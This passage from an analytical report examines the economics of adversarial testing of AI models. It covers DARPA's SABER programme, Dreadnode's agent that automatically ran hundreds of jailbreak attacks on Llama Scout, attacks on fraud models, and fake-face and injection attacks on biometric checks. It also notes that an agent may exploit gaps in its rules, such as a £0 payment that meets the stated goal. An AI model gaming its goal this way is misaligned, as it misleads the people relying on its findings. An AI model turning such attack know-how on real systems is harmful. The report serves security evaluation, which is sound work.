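The contracts also protect the companies from some of the risk of underestimating the job. DARPA reimburses BAE's costs instead of paying a fixed price. SAM Daily's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), says the research is too uncertain to price accurately, with little or no past data on the effort required. The choice is partly routine, because DARPA has blanket approval to use such contracts for all its research. Still, a firm that quotes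 a bank a fixed fee for attacking a kind of model it has never attacked before faces the same uncertainty and has to cover any overrun itself.

DARPA does not appear to have published results from the exercises. The Lockheed contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the programme has kept to the solicitation's timetable, the first exercise began in June 2026, and three of the eight field experiments had taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would begin in March 2027.

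Even if SABER succeeds, commercial testers may not benefit much. People who attend the exercises need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish. A reusable toolkit is one of the programme's main outputs, but DARPA named military testing offices and US Cyber Command as the intended users. But the contractors will keep the experience, and one of them, Kitware, sells software development to customers outside the military.

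A toolkit must also keep up with research after the programme ends. DARPA wants one that can take in new attacks and adapt them to the target and its surroundings. It asked for a contractor with experience in connecting systems that were never meant to work together. Connecting academic code to a bank's systems is a similar task. Bastian's slides describe a more ambitious goal, an autonomous tool that recommends suitable attacks when given information about the target.

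### Dreadnode's agent

Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November 2026, has already built a commercial version of that idea. The tester types a goal in ordinary English, and an AI agent picks an attack, sets its parameters, writes and runs a Python script, and files the results as an assessment. If the attack fails, the tester can ask for a different one without describing the target again.

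An agent given the same instructions twice may make different choices, but a tester can inspect the saved script, edit it and rerun it from the command line without the agent. The software also logs each input, response and score, so a colleague can trace a finding back to the exchange that produced it. These features address two of a testing firm's needs, which are to record its runs and to assemble attack code more easily.

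Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. In their case study, it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 harmful goals, and nobody wrote code by hand. Dreadnode measured the three hours but estimated the weeks that people would have needed. It did not time experts on the same job or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The company adds that, in its experience, comprehensive assessments take days.

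Dreadnode's headline success rate of 85 per cent should also be read with caution, because its results table lists only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5 per cent of the 674 attacks), along with 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Judging by the table's other figures, the rate probably counts all 573 "findings" that the software recorded, which is 85 per cent of 674. Of these, 421 were of medium severity or worse, which matches the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152 were of low severity and were apparently attacks that the model refused. Without them, the success rate would be 62.5 per cent.

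Staff can correct the software's verdict on any finding, and the software then recalculates the totals. But a client who sees only the dashboard may not realise that a "success" can include a refusal, so an automated report should define success as clearly as one written by a person.

### What remains unshown for predictive models

The agent's software covers classifiers as well as language models, which Dheekonda and colleagues present as one of its main contributions. They argue that both kinds of attack follow the same loop of proposing an input, submitting it, scoring the result and improving the input. The bank's adapter does fit this loop, with the amount and the waiting time as the inputs to improve.

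However, only 4 of the 46 attacks that Dreadnode lists are for traditional models: SimBA, NES, ZOO and HopSkipJump. All four are black-box attacks. The first three normally need scores, so a tester imitating a thief who sees only "approved" or "declined" would have to use HopSkipJump. The list does not include PGD, so the tester would have to add a gradient attack for a white-box test.

The rest of the software also focuses mainly on language models and agents. It has 15 categories for findings, such as leaked passwords, harmful content and tool misuse, but none covers a fraudulent payment that a bank approves or a malicious file that a scanner lets through. Its advice on choosing an attack is likewise about language models and agents. For classifiers, the software measures the size of the change to the input and the model's accuracy, but neither measurement shows whether an attacker could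 make that change in practice.

The agent might still work on a fraud model. A capable agent could write an adapter, add PGD and check each record against the bank's rules, but Dreadnode hasn't published a test of this. A useful trial would give the agent and an experienced tester the same unfamiliar fraud model, the same 200 blocked payments and the same 500 attempts. It would measure how many realistic payments each got through and how many hours of human help the agent needed, including the time the bank's staff spent explaining the data.

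Dheekonda and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Dreadnode staff that support the general case for automation. In the first, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges involving language models, and automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, against 47.6 per cent for manual ones. The people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. In the second, from 2025, AI models working on their own solved up to 61 per cent of 70 black-box red-teaming challenges.

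*AutoAdvExBench*, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues released in 2025, is closer to the work of testing a classifier. It gives an AI agent a published defence for an image classifier, including the code, and asks the agent to alter images so that they get past the defence. In the original results, one agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research projects. An agent using a stronger model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real ones. AI models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The gap between exercises and real code still matters when choosing a trial for an agent, because a client's code is more likely to resemble the research projects.

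### Which obstacles agents remove

Agents help most with the programming. They can update an old attack to run with new software, draft an adapter, translate a method from a paper into code and try dozens of settings overnight. They should also make it easier to add new research to a toolkit, which otherwise depends on a maintainer finding the time.

An AI agent that speeds up coding can save only the time an engagement spends on code. Suppose an engagement takes 20 working days, 8 of them spent writing and debugging code. If an agent does that part in one day, the engagement takes 13 days, and faster coding alone could not bring it below 12.

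Some of those 12 days are spent getting access. An agent can't sign an authorisation or persuade a vendor to share its model, and it may make access harder to arrange. In the Llama Scout study, an outside hosting service ran the target model, the model that wrote the attacks and the model that judged them. A bank may refuse to send its customers' payment records to such a service. The tester would then need an agent that runs on the bank's own computers, or one that writes code without seeing any real records.

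Constraints are a harder problem, because an agent will exploit any gap in the tester's rules. If the adapter for the three-input model allows a payment of £0, the score falls to 1.3 and the bank approves it. This meets the agent's stated goal but gains the thief nothing. A person might make the same mistake once and notice it, while an agent could fill a report with such payments before anyone looks. An agent can help find the rules by reading the bank's code and suggesting relationships between fields, but somebody who knows the business has to confirm them. The tester can also have the bank's investigators examine a random sample of the agent's successes.

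Failed attacks need the same scrutiny. An agent can run the standard checks on a failed attack, and it is more likely than a tired tester to run all of them. But if the agent wrote both the attack and the check, the same misunderstanding could make both wrong. A better test is to see whether the attack finds a weakness that someone else planted.

The tester and the client also have to judge how much harm a finding could do. Even when the model's output is plainly wrong, it can be hard to tell whether a thief could resell the goods, how soon the bank would notice, or whether a patch on a road sign would cause a crash or a brief stop. An agent can estimate these things if it has the right information, but the client bears the consequences, so it should decide which losses it can accept.

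Agents also change the calculation for criminals, who can use them to develop attacks. The invented card thief made £170 from each run of the attack. If developing it took a month of work that the thief values at £2,000, the attack would have to succeed 12 times to pay for itself. If an agent cut the development cost to £200, two successful runs would be enough. Attacks that were too much trouble for an ordinary criminal could become worth trying, and banks that had good reason not to buy a test might need to reconsider.

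## What an assessment costs and why few firms sell it

No supplier appears to publish a price for a complete attack on a fraud model, malware detector or face matcher. A buyer can make a rough estimate from the day rates and licence fees that suppliers publish, and from the values that governments publish for some contracts.

### Published prices

Most of the public prices come from G-Cloud, a catalogue that UK public bodies use to buy cloud software and related services. Its rules, published on the government's contract register, Contracts Finder, require suppliers to give enough detail for buyers to calculate the final price without contacting them. For AI testing, however, suppliers generally give a price per day and leave the number of days open. Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025), for example, adds that one of the consultancy's staff must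 scope each job.

Two technology companies come closest to offering what the bank needs. Naimuri's *AI Assurance* advertises tests for poisoning and adversarial attacks, and covers forecasting and computer vision. Faculty's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* offers red teaming for generative and "traditional" AI. Neither listing describes an attack the company has carried out. The table also includes three security firms: Razorthorn, CSA Cyber (*CSA GCloud 15 Pricing Principles*, 2026) and an unnamed supplier whose rate card is *G Cloud 14* (Digital Marketplace, 2026).

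| Supplier | AI testing, per day | Ordinary penetration testing, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | £700–£3,000 | – |
| Naimuri | £302–£1,396 | – |
| Unnamed, on Digital Marketplace | £1,600 | £1,200 |
| Razorthorn Security | £1,000–£1,350 | £900–£1,150 |
| CSA Cyber | From £750–£950, by seniority | From £750–£950, by seniority |

Faculty's and Naimuri's prices may have changed, because they come from an edition of the catalogue that Nasstar says was due to expire in late October 2026.

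The security firms charge little or no extra for AI testing. Razorthorn charges the same rate for AI red teaming as for ordinary red teaming. The unnamed supplier charges a third more for AI penetration testing than for ordinary penetration testing, but less than the £1,800 it charges for a red-team exercise. If these firms were hiring out rare specialists in attacking classifiers, they would probably charge more. They may instead be sending their usual testers to probe chatbots. Razorthorn Security's *AI Red Teaming*, an earlier listing, includes many qualifications in subjects such as web applications and wireless networks, but none specific to machine learning. AI testing may also be a new service. Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2024), apparently an older rate card from the unnamed supplier, doesn't include it.

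Prices for testing software vary widely. Advai listed its platform at £30,000 a licence a month, which would pay for about 19 days of work at £1,600 a day. The listing covers images and text, so a bank would probably need a version customised for its payment records, which Advai charges for separately.

At the other extreme, Mphasis' *Robustness Measures* costs $10 an hour on Amazon's online marketplace, plus the cost of the computer it runs on. The user uploads an image classifier built with a particular library, training and test images in a fixed format, and the size of the change to allow. The software runs one attack and returns four measures of robustness. The attack takes a single step along the gradient, so it is weaker than PGD, which takes many small steps. The price is low because the client does all the work of adapting the model and data to the software. The latest listing shows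 no customer reviews.

Public contracts are larger, but they seem to have paid for research rather than a test of one deployed model. DASA, the UK defence accelerator, awarded Advai £296,415 for about a year's work from September 2022 (Contracts Finder, 2022) and £314,434 for most of 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). The UK's defence laboratory paid City University about £150,000 to look for weaknesses in machine vision (BidStats, *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI Systems*, 2022). The AI Safety Institute paid Faculty £298,630 for less than five months of work on language models, which mapped how attackers might get past the safeguards of advanced AI systems (Contracts Finder, 2024).

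### An invented cost model

As an invented example, suppose that testing a predictive model takes 60 specialist days, 40 of them spent fitting attacks to the client's data and systems, while testing a chatbot takes 25 days, 5 of them specific to the client. Suppose also that each day is priced at $2,000, which is close to the unnamed supplier's £1,600 ($2,080 at $1.30 to the pound).

| | Predictive model | Chatbot |
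|---|---|---|
| Days of work that the firm can reuse | 20 | 20 |
| Client-specific days | 40 | 5 |
| Price | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Price if software halves the client-specific days | $80,000 | $45,000 |

Both tests include 20 days of reusable work, so the $70,000 difference comes entirely from the client-specific days. Software that halved those days in both tests would cut the difference to $35,000, but the predictive test would still be 78 per cent more expensive. To bring it down to the chatbot test's original price, the software would have to remove 35 of its 40 client-specific days. That would be difficult, because some of those days are spent getting access and confirming which changes a thief could make.

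The saving could still decide whether a client buys. The bank in the earlier purchase rule example expected a benefit of $120,000 from a test, so it would only break even at the full price. At $80,000, it would come out $40,000 ahead. The test would then be worth buying if the chance of an attack were above 13 per cent, rather than 20 per cent.

Some clients couldn't pay the full price. UK Export Finance, a government agency, set aside £70,000 a year for its contract with a penetration-testing firm. At £1,600 a day, that would cover 25 days of work (£40,000) but not 60 (£96,000).

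The low figure for chatbots may be too low. Bridewell's *AI/LLM Penetration Testing Service* argues that language-model deployments differ so much that each needs its own testing approach. Bridewell has a reason to say this because it sells tailored tests, but a chatbot that can issue refunds does need different tests from one that only answers questions. If a chatbot needed 20 client-specific days instead of 5, its test would cost $80,000.

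A longer job can be better business for the supplier, which earns $2,000 for each day of work on either kind of test. Suppose each sales pitch takes 10 unpaid days and half of all pitches succeed, so each sale takes 20 unpaid days. The firm then earns $1,500 per working day from predictive tests ($120,000 over 80 days) and $1,111 from chatbot tests ($50,000 over 45 days). But if only one in ten pitches for predictive tests succeeds, each sale takes 100 unpaid days and the firm earns $750 per working day from them. The number of willing clients can therefore matter more than the length of the job.

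Fixed prices make predictive tests riskier for the firm than chatbot tests. If staff cost $1,400 a day, the firm expects a profit of $36,000 on the predictive test and $15,000 on the chatbot test. If the client-specific work takes 50 per cent longer than planned, the predictive test needs 20 extra days and its profit falls to $8,000. The chatbot test needs two and a half extra days and its profit falls to $11,500. A firm can avoid this risk by charging for the time it takes, as Naimuri does, but then the client doesn't know the final bill in advance.

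The firm also has to pay for the software. If a toolkit costs $200,000 to build and saves $40,000 per predictive test by halving the client-specific days, the firm recovers the cost after five tests. That takes six months at ten tests a year, but five years at one test a year, by which time some of the attack code may no longer run. This could stop a small market from growing, because too few clients buy tests to fund the tools that would make tests cheaper.

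### Why clients rarely ask

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers with experience of predictive models in companies. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and only one had deliberately checked a model for weaknesses to such attacks.

Part of the problem was a lack of motivation. The interviewees mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, and that seldom included attacks on models. Company security training covered subjects such as passwords and phishing. Clients didn't ask for protection either. One interviewee, who worked for a defence contractor and saw attacks on models as a routine concern, still had to persuade outside data suppliers that the threat was real.

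Hardly any interviewees knew whose job it was to protect a model. Different people named security staff, the IT department, web developers or the company's owner. One said, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security". A testing firm would struggle to find the right person to call at such a company.

Teams that could have worked together often worked separately. A manager who built models for a bank had never worked on a project with the information security team. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had collected or processed their training data. A security team may therefore have money to test a fraud model but know little about it, while the people who built it have no testing budget.

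Time and money were short too. The defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. Hiring outside testers for a few weeks seems cheaper, but the company would still need someone to act on their findings. Some interviewees also worried that a defence would make the model less accurate. One, discussing a bank, thought any loss of accuracy would be unacceptable because it would cost the bank money.

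Some interviewees misunderstood the risk. One worked at a company that let outsiders query its model over the internet, but believed an evasion attack would require access to the company's internal systems. Another, whose clients could also submit inputs, assumed ordinary security would be enough. Given these beliefs, neither would have had much reason to buy a test. A third showed some interest in testing by promising colleagues a treat if they could break the model, but the colleagues looked for unusual inputs rather than imitating an attacker.

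Mink and colleagues recruited interviewees through the freelancing website Upwork and warn that their sample doesn't represent the whole industry. Freelancers may be less likely than permanent staff to know who controls a company's security budget. The interviews were also about defences, not buying tests. But the finding that nobody is responsible for the problem fits the earlier Microsoft study, in which few organisations were ready to assign staff to it.

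### How security firms choose what to sell

The best evidence from the sellers' side is *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study of UK red teams for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The researchers approached 294 organisations and interviewed senior staff at 18 of them in early 2025. The study therefore reflects a small group who were willing to talk, and it is mostly about attacks on networks and ordinary software.

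The interviewees said that clients bought their services mainly to satisfy regulators. Suppliers competed hard on price, especially for basic tests, and buyers often couldn't tell good work from bad. One interviewee said that buyers "don't necessarily know what good looks like". This makes a careful test of a fraud model harder to sell, because a cheaper rival can run a standard set of attacks with the default settings and deliver a report that looks just as impressive.

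Some large firms spent 10 to 20 per cent of their annual budgets on research, and smaller ones spent close to 90 per cent, but they mostly researched what clients were already asking for. Tools for attacking Apple and Linux systems, for instance, lagged far behind those for Windows because few clients wanted Apple or Linux systems tested. Low demand may also be holding back research on attacks against predictive models. If so, firms won't turn a promising academic paper into a commercial service until somebody offers to pay for the service.

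Firms generally hired specialists only when they had enough client work for them, and otherwise trained junior staff. Interviewees saw no demand for AI expertise and weren't trying to recruit it. That has probably changed since early 2025, as more firms have begun to sell AI tests, but the new demand is mostly for people who can test chatbots and agents. UK firms also struggled to match American salaries, which would make it hard to hire someone who could earn more building models.

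A few interviewees described firms that win red-team contracts without the necessary skills, then pass the work to small specialists. If this also happens with AI, a bank could hire a well-known consultancy and get a test from a company it has never heard of.

### Competing explanations

At least eight reasons could explain why so few firms attack predictive models for clients. Several of them also apply to chatbots, which plenty of firms test, so a good explanation has to account for the difference.

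Suppliers can reuse little of their work from one client to the next. This is a good explanation for why few firms sell assessments of predictive models, because the hostile prompts used to test language models are much easier to reuse. The Mphasis product shows that a reusable test is possible if the client fits it to its own model. No supplier appears to have published how many days it spends on each part of a job, so it is unknown how much the lack of reuse matters.

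*Better returns from generative AI* would also explain the difference, and this fits how Mindgard, NetSPI and investors have moved towards chatbots and agents. But the returns may be better simply because more clients ask for tests of those systems.

*Scarce staff* could be a greater problem for predictive models than for chatbots, because a tester can begin attacking a chatbot with typed prompts but may need to calculate gradients and understand fraud to attack a bank's model. G-Cloud listings suggest that these skills are often found in different companies. Faculty offered AI red teaming but answered "no" when asked whether it provided security services, whereas Razorthorn offered many security services but listed no qualifications in machine learning. According to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), DSIT awarded a £160,750 contract for red teaming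 of AI models without competition, on the grounds that only Turing Innovations could do the work. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a buyer has to give some such reason to avoid a competition. There is also evidence against a shortage: DARPA's programme attracted 51 bids in one competition, and day rates for AI testing are not especially high.

Many buyers in the security industry can't judge a test's quality. The problem may be worse for predictive models, because a manager can recognise an offensive answer from a chatbot but may not know whether 57 per cent robust accuracy is good. A recognised qualification would help, but Mink and colleagues knew of none in 2023.

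*The lack of a budget owner* has good support from the interviews. It might affect predictive models more if companies review the security of a new chatbot before launch but leave an older fraud model with the team that built it. Mink and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of model.

*The small number of known losses* could have a similar effect. A successful attack on a fraud model can easily go unnoticed, whereas anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake. A security manager would find it easier to get money to deal with chatbot mistakes if the directors have already read about them.

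*Liability for a clean report* has the least evidence behind it. If testers find nothing and a thief then beats the model, the client might blame the testers. One set of G-Cloud terms on Contracts Finder requires suppliers to carry at least £1 million of professional indemnity insurance per claim, but the requirement isn't specific to AI. Razorthorn and the unnamed supplier both include such insurance in their day rates for every service. Liability also doesn't easily explain the preference for chatbots, unless clients are much more likely to sue over a predictive model. A 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim costs $10,000 on average, which would be two thirds of the planned profit on the invented chatbot test but only 28 per cent of the profit on the predictive one.

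*In-house testing* may take away some of the best customers. The DSIT interviewees included staff from Starling Bank and Santander, so some banks evidently have their own red teams. But these teams may never attack a fraud model, and only one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of a team at their workplace dedicated to attacks on machine learning. In-house testing doesn't explain why smaller companies don't buy tests.

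Weak demand and little reuse of work between clients are probably the main reasons few firms sell assessments. Mink and colleagues found few people who would think of asking for a test, and DSIT found that suppliers wait to be asked. The few clients who do ask are expensive to serve because each needs its own work. This judgement rests on small studies, and the observations in the table could overturn it.

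| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Little reuse | A firm that tests only card-fraud models needs far fewer days for its fifth client than for its first |
| Better returns from generative AI | Suppliers turn away paying clients with predictive models, and return to them if chatbot work dries up |
| Scarce staff | Clients wait months for a test, and specialists in attacking classifiers charge much more than chatbot testers |
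| Buyers can't judge quality | Sales rise after a trusted body starts certifying testers, even if prices stay the same |
| No budget owner | Companies that put one person in charge of model security buy tests, while similar companies don't |
| Few known losses | Sales jump after a costly attack becomes public |
| Liability | Insurers charge more to cover predictive tests, and more firms offer them when clients agree to limit claims |
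| In-house testing | Large companies employ many people to attack their own classifiers, and outside firms sell mainly to small ones |

A researcher could easily find out whether the shortage is mainly one of buyers or of sellers by asking each supplier how many requests it received last year for attacks on predictive models, and how many it turned down. Many refusals would suggest that suppliers lack staff or have better-paid work elsewhere, while low demand would be the likelier explanation if they received few or no requests.

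A government could learn more by offering free tests to 50 randomly chosen banks and insurers, and full-price tests to another 50. If most of the first group accepted and hardly any of the second did, price would be the main barrier, and better software could help by making tests cheaper. If few accepted even a free test, cutting the price would do little. The government should also record why firms refused, because a bank that can't spare its engineers for two weeks has a different problem from one that sees no threat.

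## Attack tests that certifiers, laws and standards call for

Companies that sell face and fingerprint recognition routinely pay laboratories to attack their products, because customers want proof that a fake face or fingerprint won't fool the product. Outside organizations also regularly test antivirus products. Hardly anyone demands a similar test of a bank's fraud model, and general AI laws and standards do little to change that.

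### Attacking a face check with fakes

A *presentation attack* is an attempt to fool a biometric system by showing its sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone fingertip. According to iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing*, the attacker may want to pass as somebody else or to avoid a watch list. Many products include presentation attack detection (PAD), usually a predictive model that labels whatever is in front of the sensor as a live person or a fake. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test PAD and report the results.

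iBeta, a US laboratory, describes its procedure in *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. It first records the product's version and the exact device, because a different camera can change the result. The testers present fakes made from volunteers, and they also present real people to the sensor. iBeta uses willing volunteers because their help produces better fakes. It wants to test the product, not its own staff's skill at lifting fingerprints.

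The laboratory reports two error rates:

attack error rate = fakes accepted as live / fakes presented

genuine error rate = live people rejected as fakes / live people presented

The standard calls these the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Laboratories calculate the APCER separately for each kind of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of six kinds of fake. The product rejects every attempt with five of the kinds but accepts 60 of the 150 attempts with latex masks. Its average error rate is 60/900, or 6.7 per cent, but its error rate for latex masks is 40 per cent.

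A vendor can reduce the first rate by making the product stricter, but the product will then reject more genuine users. iBeta therefore fails any product that rejects genuine users more than 15 per cent of the time.

### Levels, pass marks and customers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no levels, although vendors often advertise that a product has passed "ISO Level 1" or "Level 2". A glossary entry from the security vendor VU Security, *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, explains that the levels belong to iBeta's own programme, which sorts fakes by the time, skill, equipment and money needed to make them. Level 1 covers cheap fakes that are easy to build. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) also attributed the levels to the standard, so the confusion is understandable. A buyer should ask which laboratory ran the test and which fakes it used.

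The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logins without passwords, runs its own certification scheme. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), accredited laboratories carry out the tests and FIDO issues the certificate. The scheme also tests how accurately a product recognises people, which a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover. Under FIDO's main measure, an attack counts as successful only if the system accepts the fake as the enrolled person, so a mask that looks alive but doesn't resemble that person would count as a failed attack.

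FIDO has let products pass if they accepted fakes in no more than 15 per cent of attempts at Level 1 and 7 per cent at Level 2, according to the history of changes in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023). In a test of 150 attempts, a product could accept 22 fakes and pass Level 1, or 10 and pass Level 2. These limits are generous if an attacker can try again. An attacker with a 7 per cent chance of success on each try has a 20 per cent chance of getting in within three independent tries, and at 15 per cent per try the chance is 39 per cent. FIDO replaced Level 1 with a new set of levels in March 2022, so buyers should check which edition of the rules a certificate refers to.

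Most of the demand for these tests comes from customers rather than the law. Before FIDO launched its certification scheme in 2018, vendors had to prove their products' performance separately to each business customer, according to SecureIDNews' *FIDO launches Biometric Component Certification Program to grade biometric products* (2018). A single certificate could replace much of that work. Buyers also ask for test results in tenders. Google's compatibility rules for Android phones limit how often fakes may fool the strongest class of fingerprint and face sensors.

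### Video that bypasses the camera

An attacker can also skip the camera and feed a prepared video straight into the software. The fraudsters who passed the identity check in China's tax system did this with modified phones, according to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. A product could pass every test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and still be vulnerable to this attack, because the standard considers only attacks at the sensor. The standard also excludes any assessment of the whole system's security (ISO, 2023).

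A deepfake video played on a tablet in front of the camera is a presentation attack, and FIDO added deepfake videos to its tests in August 2023. The same video fed in through software that imitates a camera is an *injection attack*, which needs a different test.

The European standards body CEN published a specification for testing defences against injection, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and ISO began work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Injection tests are harder to standardise than tests with masks. A laboratory can hold a mask up to any camera, but the methods of injecting video depend on the phone, its operating system and the checks in each vendor's app. The tester also has to pair each injection method with a suitable video. Five methods and six kinds of video make 30 combinations, and an update to the app may block some of them before the next test.

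### Anti-malware tests

AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and SE Labs in the UK regularly compare antivirus products. In a typical test, the laboratory installs each product on an identical computer, exposes the computer to recent malicious files and web links, and checks for infection. It also runs harmless programs to count false alarms. Vendors use good results in their advertising, and Microsoft has required members of its programme for antivirus companies to pass an independent test.

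These tests stay more current than a fixed set of masks because laboratories keep collecting the new malware that criminals release. But most of the samples come from criminals rather than from a tester trying to fool a particular product. A laboratory's collection was unlikely to include files altered like those that fooled Cylance's detector in 2019, so ordinary tests could have missed that weakness.

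AV-Comparatives also runs a test in which its staff build targeted attacks. This test is closer to an expert engagement, although every product still faces the same attacks.

### What makes a test routine

Face checks and antivirus products share several advantages that a bank's own fraud model lacks.

| | Face check | Antivirus product | Bank's own fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell a live face from a fake | Tell malware from harmless files | Score payments for one bank's customers |
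| Known attacks | Photographs, masks, videos | Large collections of criminals' malware | Thieves' methods, which banks rarely publish |
| Common interface | A camera | An operating system such as Windows | Fields chosen by the bank's engineers |
| Who asks for the result | Business customers, phone platforms | Microsoft, corporate buyers | Usually nobody |
| Who shares the cost | All the product's customers | All the product's customers | One bank |

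The common interface saves programming time and also spares testers from having to show that an attack could really be carried out. A laboratory that attacks a face check with a real mask doesn't need to ask whether the mask could exist, and one that runs real malware doesn't need to prove that the file still works. But testers who attack a fraud model through its input fields have to work out for themselves which changes are possible.

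Testing also costs less per customer when many customers share the same model. If a hypothetical vendor sold one fraud model to 40 banks, a $120,000 test would cost $3,000 per bank, while a bank that built its own model would pay the full price. Routine tests are therefore most likely to develop for fraud products with many customers.

Such a test could submit payments instead of changing a model's inputs directly. Banks and card networks exchange payment details in a common format, ISO 8583, so a laboratory could send the same fraudulent payments to several products. It would first have to give each product several months of invented payment history, because fraud models calculate many of their inputs from past behaviour. It would also need agreed thresholds and rules, because a product could stop all the fraud by blocking every payment.

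Somebody would still have to ask for the result of an attack test, and banks don't appear to press fraud-model vendors for proof the way customers pressed face-recognition vendors. Card networks could create the demand by requiring a test, as they already require penetration tests of the computer networks that handle card data.

### What a fixed test misses

Anyone can buy ISO/IEC 30107-3, which includes a classification of known attacks, for 181 Swiss francs. A vendor can train its product on the kinds of fake that laboratories are likely to use, and the product may then pass without getting much better at recognising other kinds. Even if all 150 attempts with a particular fake fail, that fake's true success rate could still be about 2 per cent.

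Test lists can also lag behind the attacks criminals use. ID.me saw people hold up deepfakes to its face check in the second half of 2020, about three years before FIDO added deepfake videos to its tests. iBeta introduced a third level for face recognition in 2025 to cover sophisticated, targeted attacks, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. A Level 2 certificate from the year before is now weaker evidence that a product can withstand the attacks it will face, even if the product is no worse than it was.

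iBeta's letter names the version the laboratory tested, so it is weak evidence about a version the vendor retrained six months later. Buyers should compare the version in the letter with the one they are getting.

One solution is to combine the fixed test with an open-ended one. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020), a standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, adds penetration testing, in which the tester tries variations on the fakes. If a product rejects a paper mask, for example, the tester might try thicker paper or different lighting. The tester then rates how difficult the successful attacks were. Open-ended testing is more likely to uncover a new weakness, but it depends more on the tester's skill, which makes products harder to compare.

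### Being robust and being tested

A law can require a model to resist attacks without requiring an attack test, and even a required test might not need an outside tester. The table compares the EU's AI Act, a technical standard, NIST's draft security controls, and rules for banks on these points.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the model resist attacks? | Must someone attack it? | Must an outsider do it? |
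|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Not explicitly | Usually not |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | No, it describes how to assess robustness | No | No |
| NIST controls for predictive AI | Voluntary draft | Each organisation sets its own target | Proposed, but not yet written | Not in the draft |
| US bank guidance | Current, not enforceable | Not specifically | No | No |
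| Canadian bank guidance | Takes effect in May 2027 | Depends on the bank's assessment of risk | Left to a risk-based review | The bank's own staff can review models |
| EU resilience tests for major financial firms | In force | Covers whole systems | Yes, but not necessarily the model | Sometimes, and always for the largest banks |

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidential information. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics they defined in advance. It doesn't explicitly require these tests to include attacks, although a developer may struggle to show that a system resists evasion without attacking it.

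The EU has postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

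Many of the models that criminals want to fool fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly leaves out financial fraud detection. It covers systems that identify people in a crowd, but not face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Malware detectors aren't on the list either, and a car's pedestrian detector comes mainly under vehicle-safety law. The Act could therefore require a bank to show that its loan model resists attacks, but would not require this for its fraud model.

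Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems can check their own compliance. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their developers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law). If the assessor isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it can run its own.

The harmonised standards could turn Article 15's general duty into a specific test. A developer who follows one is presumed to comply, so many will do whatever it requires. But the standards were not all ready when the EU agreed to the delay, which was partly meant to give companies access to them before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Laboratories could sell a common test if the final standards on robustness and cybersecurity require attacks within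 stated limits, but developers may buy paper audits instead if a written risk assessment is enough.

The Act is more explicit about testing the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required their developers to conduct and document adversarial testing. This gives testing firms another reason to focus on generative AI.

### Proof instead of attack

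ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove that no allowed change to the input will alter a model's decision, something an attack test can't prove.

The proof is easy for the three-input fraud model. Changing each input by up to one unit lowers the score by at most 1.5, so a payment that scores 3.6 will still score at least 2.1 and stay blocked after any attack within that limit. The earlier £500 payment, which scored 3.3, has no such guarantee.

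Neural networks are harder because the same input affects the output by many routes. Suppose that *x* lies between 0 and 1, and that part of a network calculates *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0, but simple proof software that keeps only the range of each number will subtract one range from the other and get a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the calculated range of outputs so wide that the software can't prove the network is robust, even if it is. More precise methods exist, but they need more computation.

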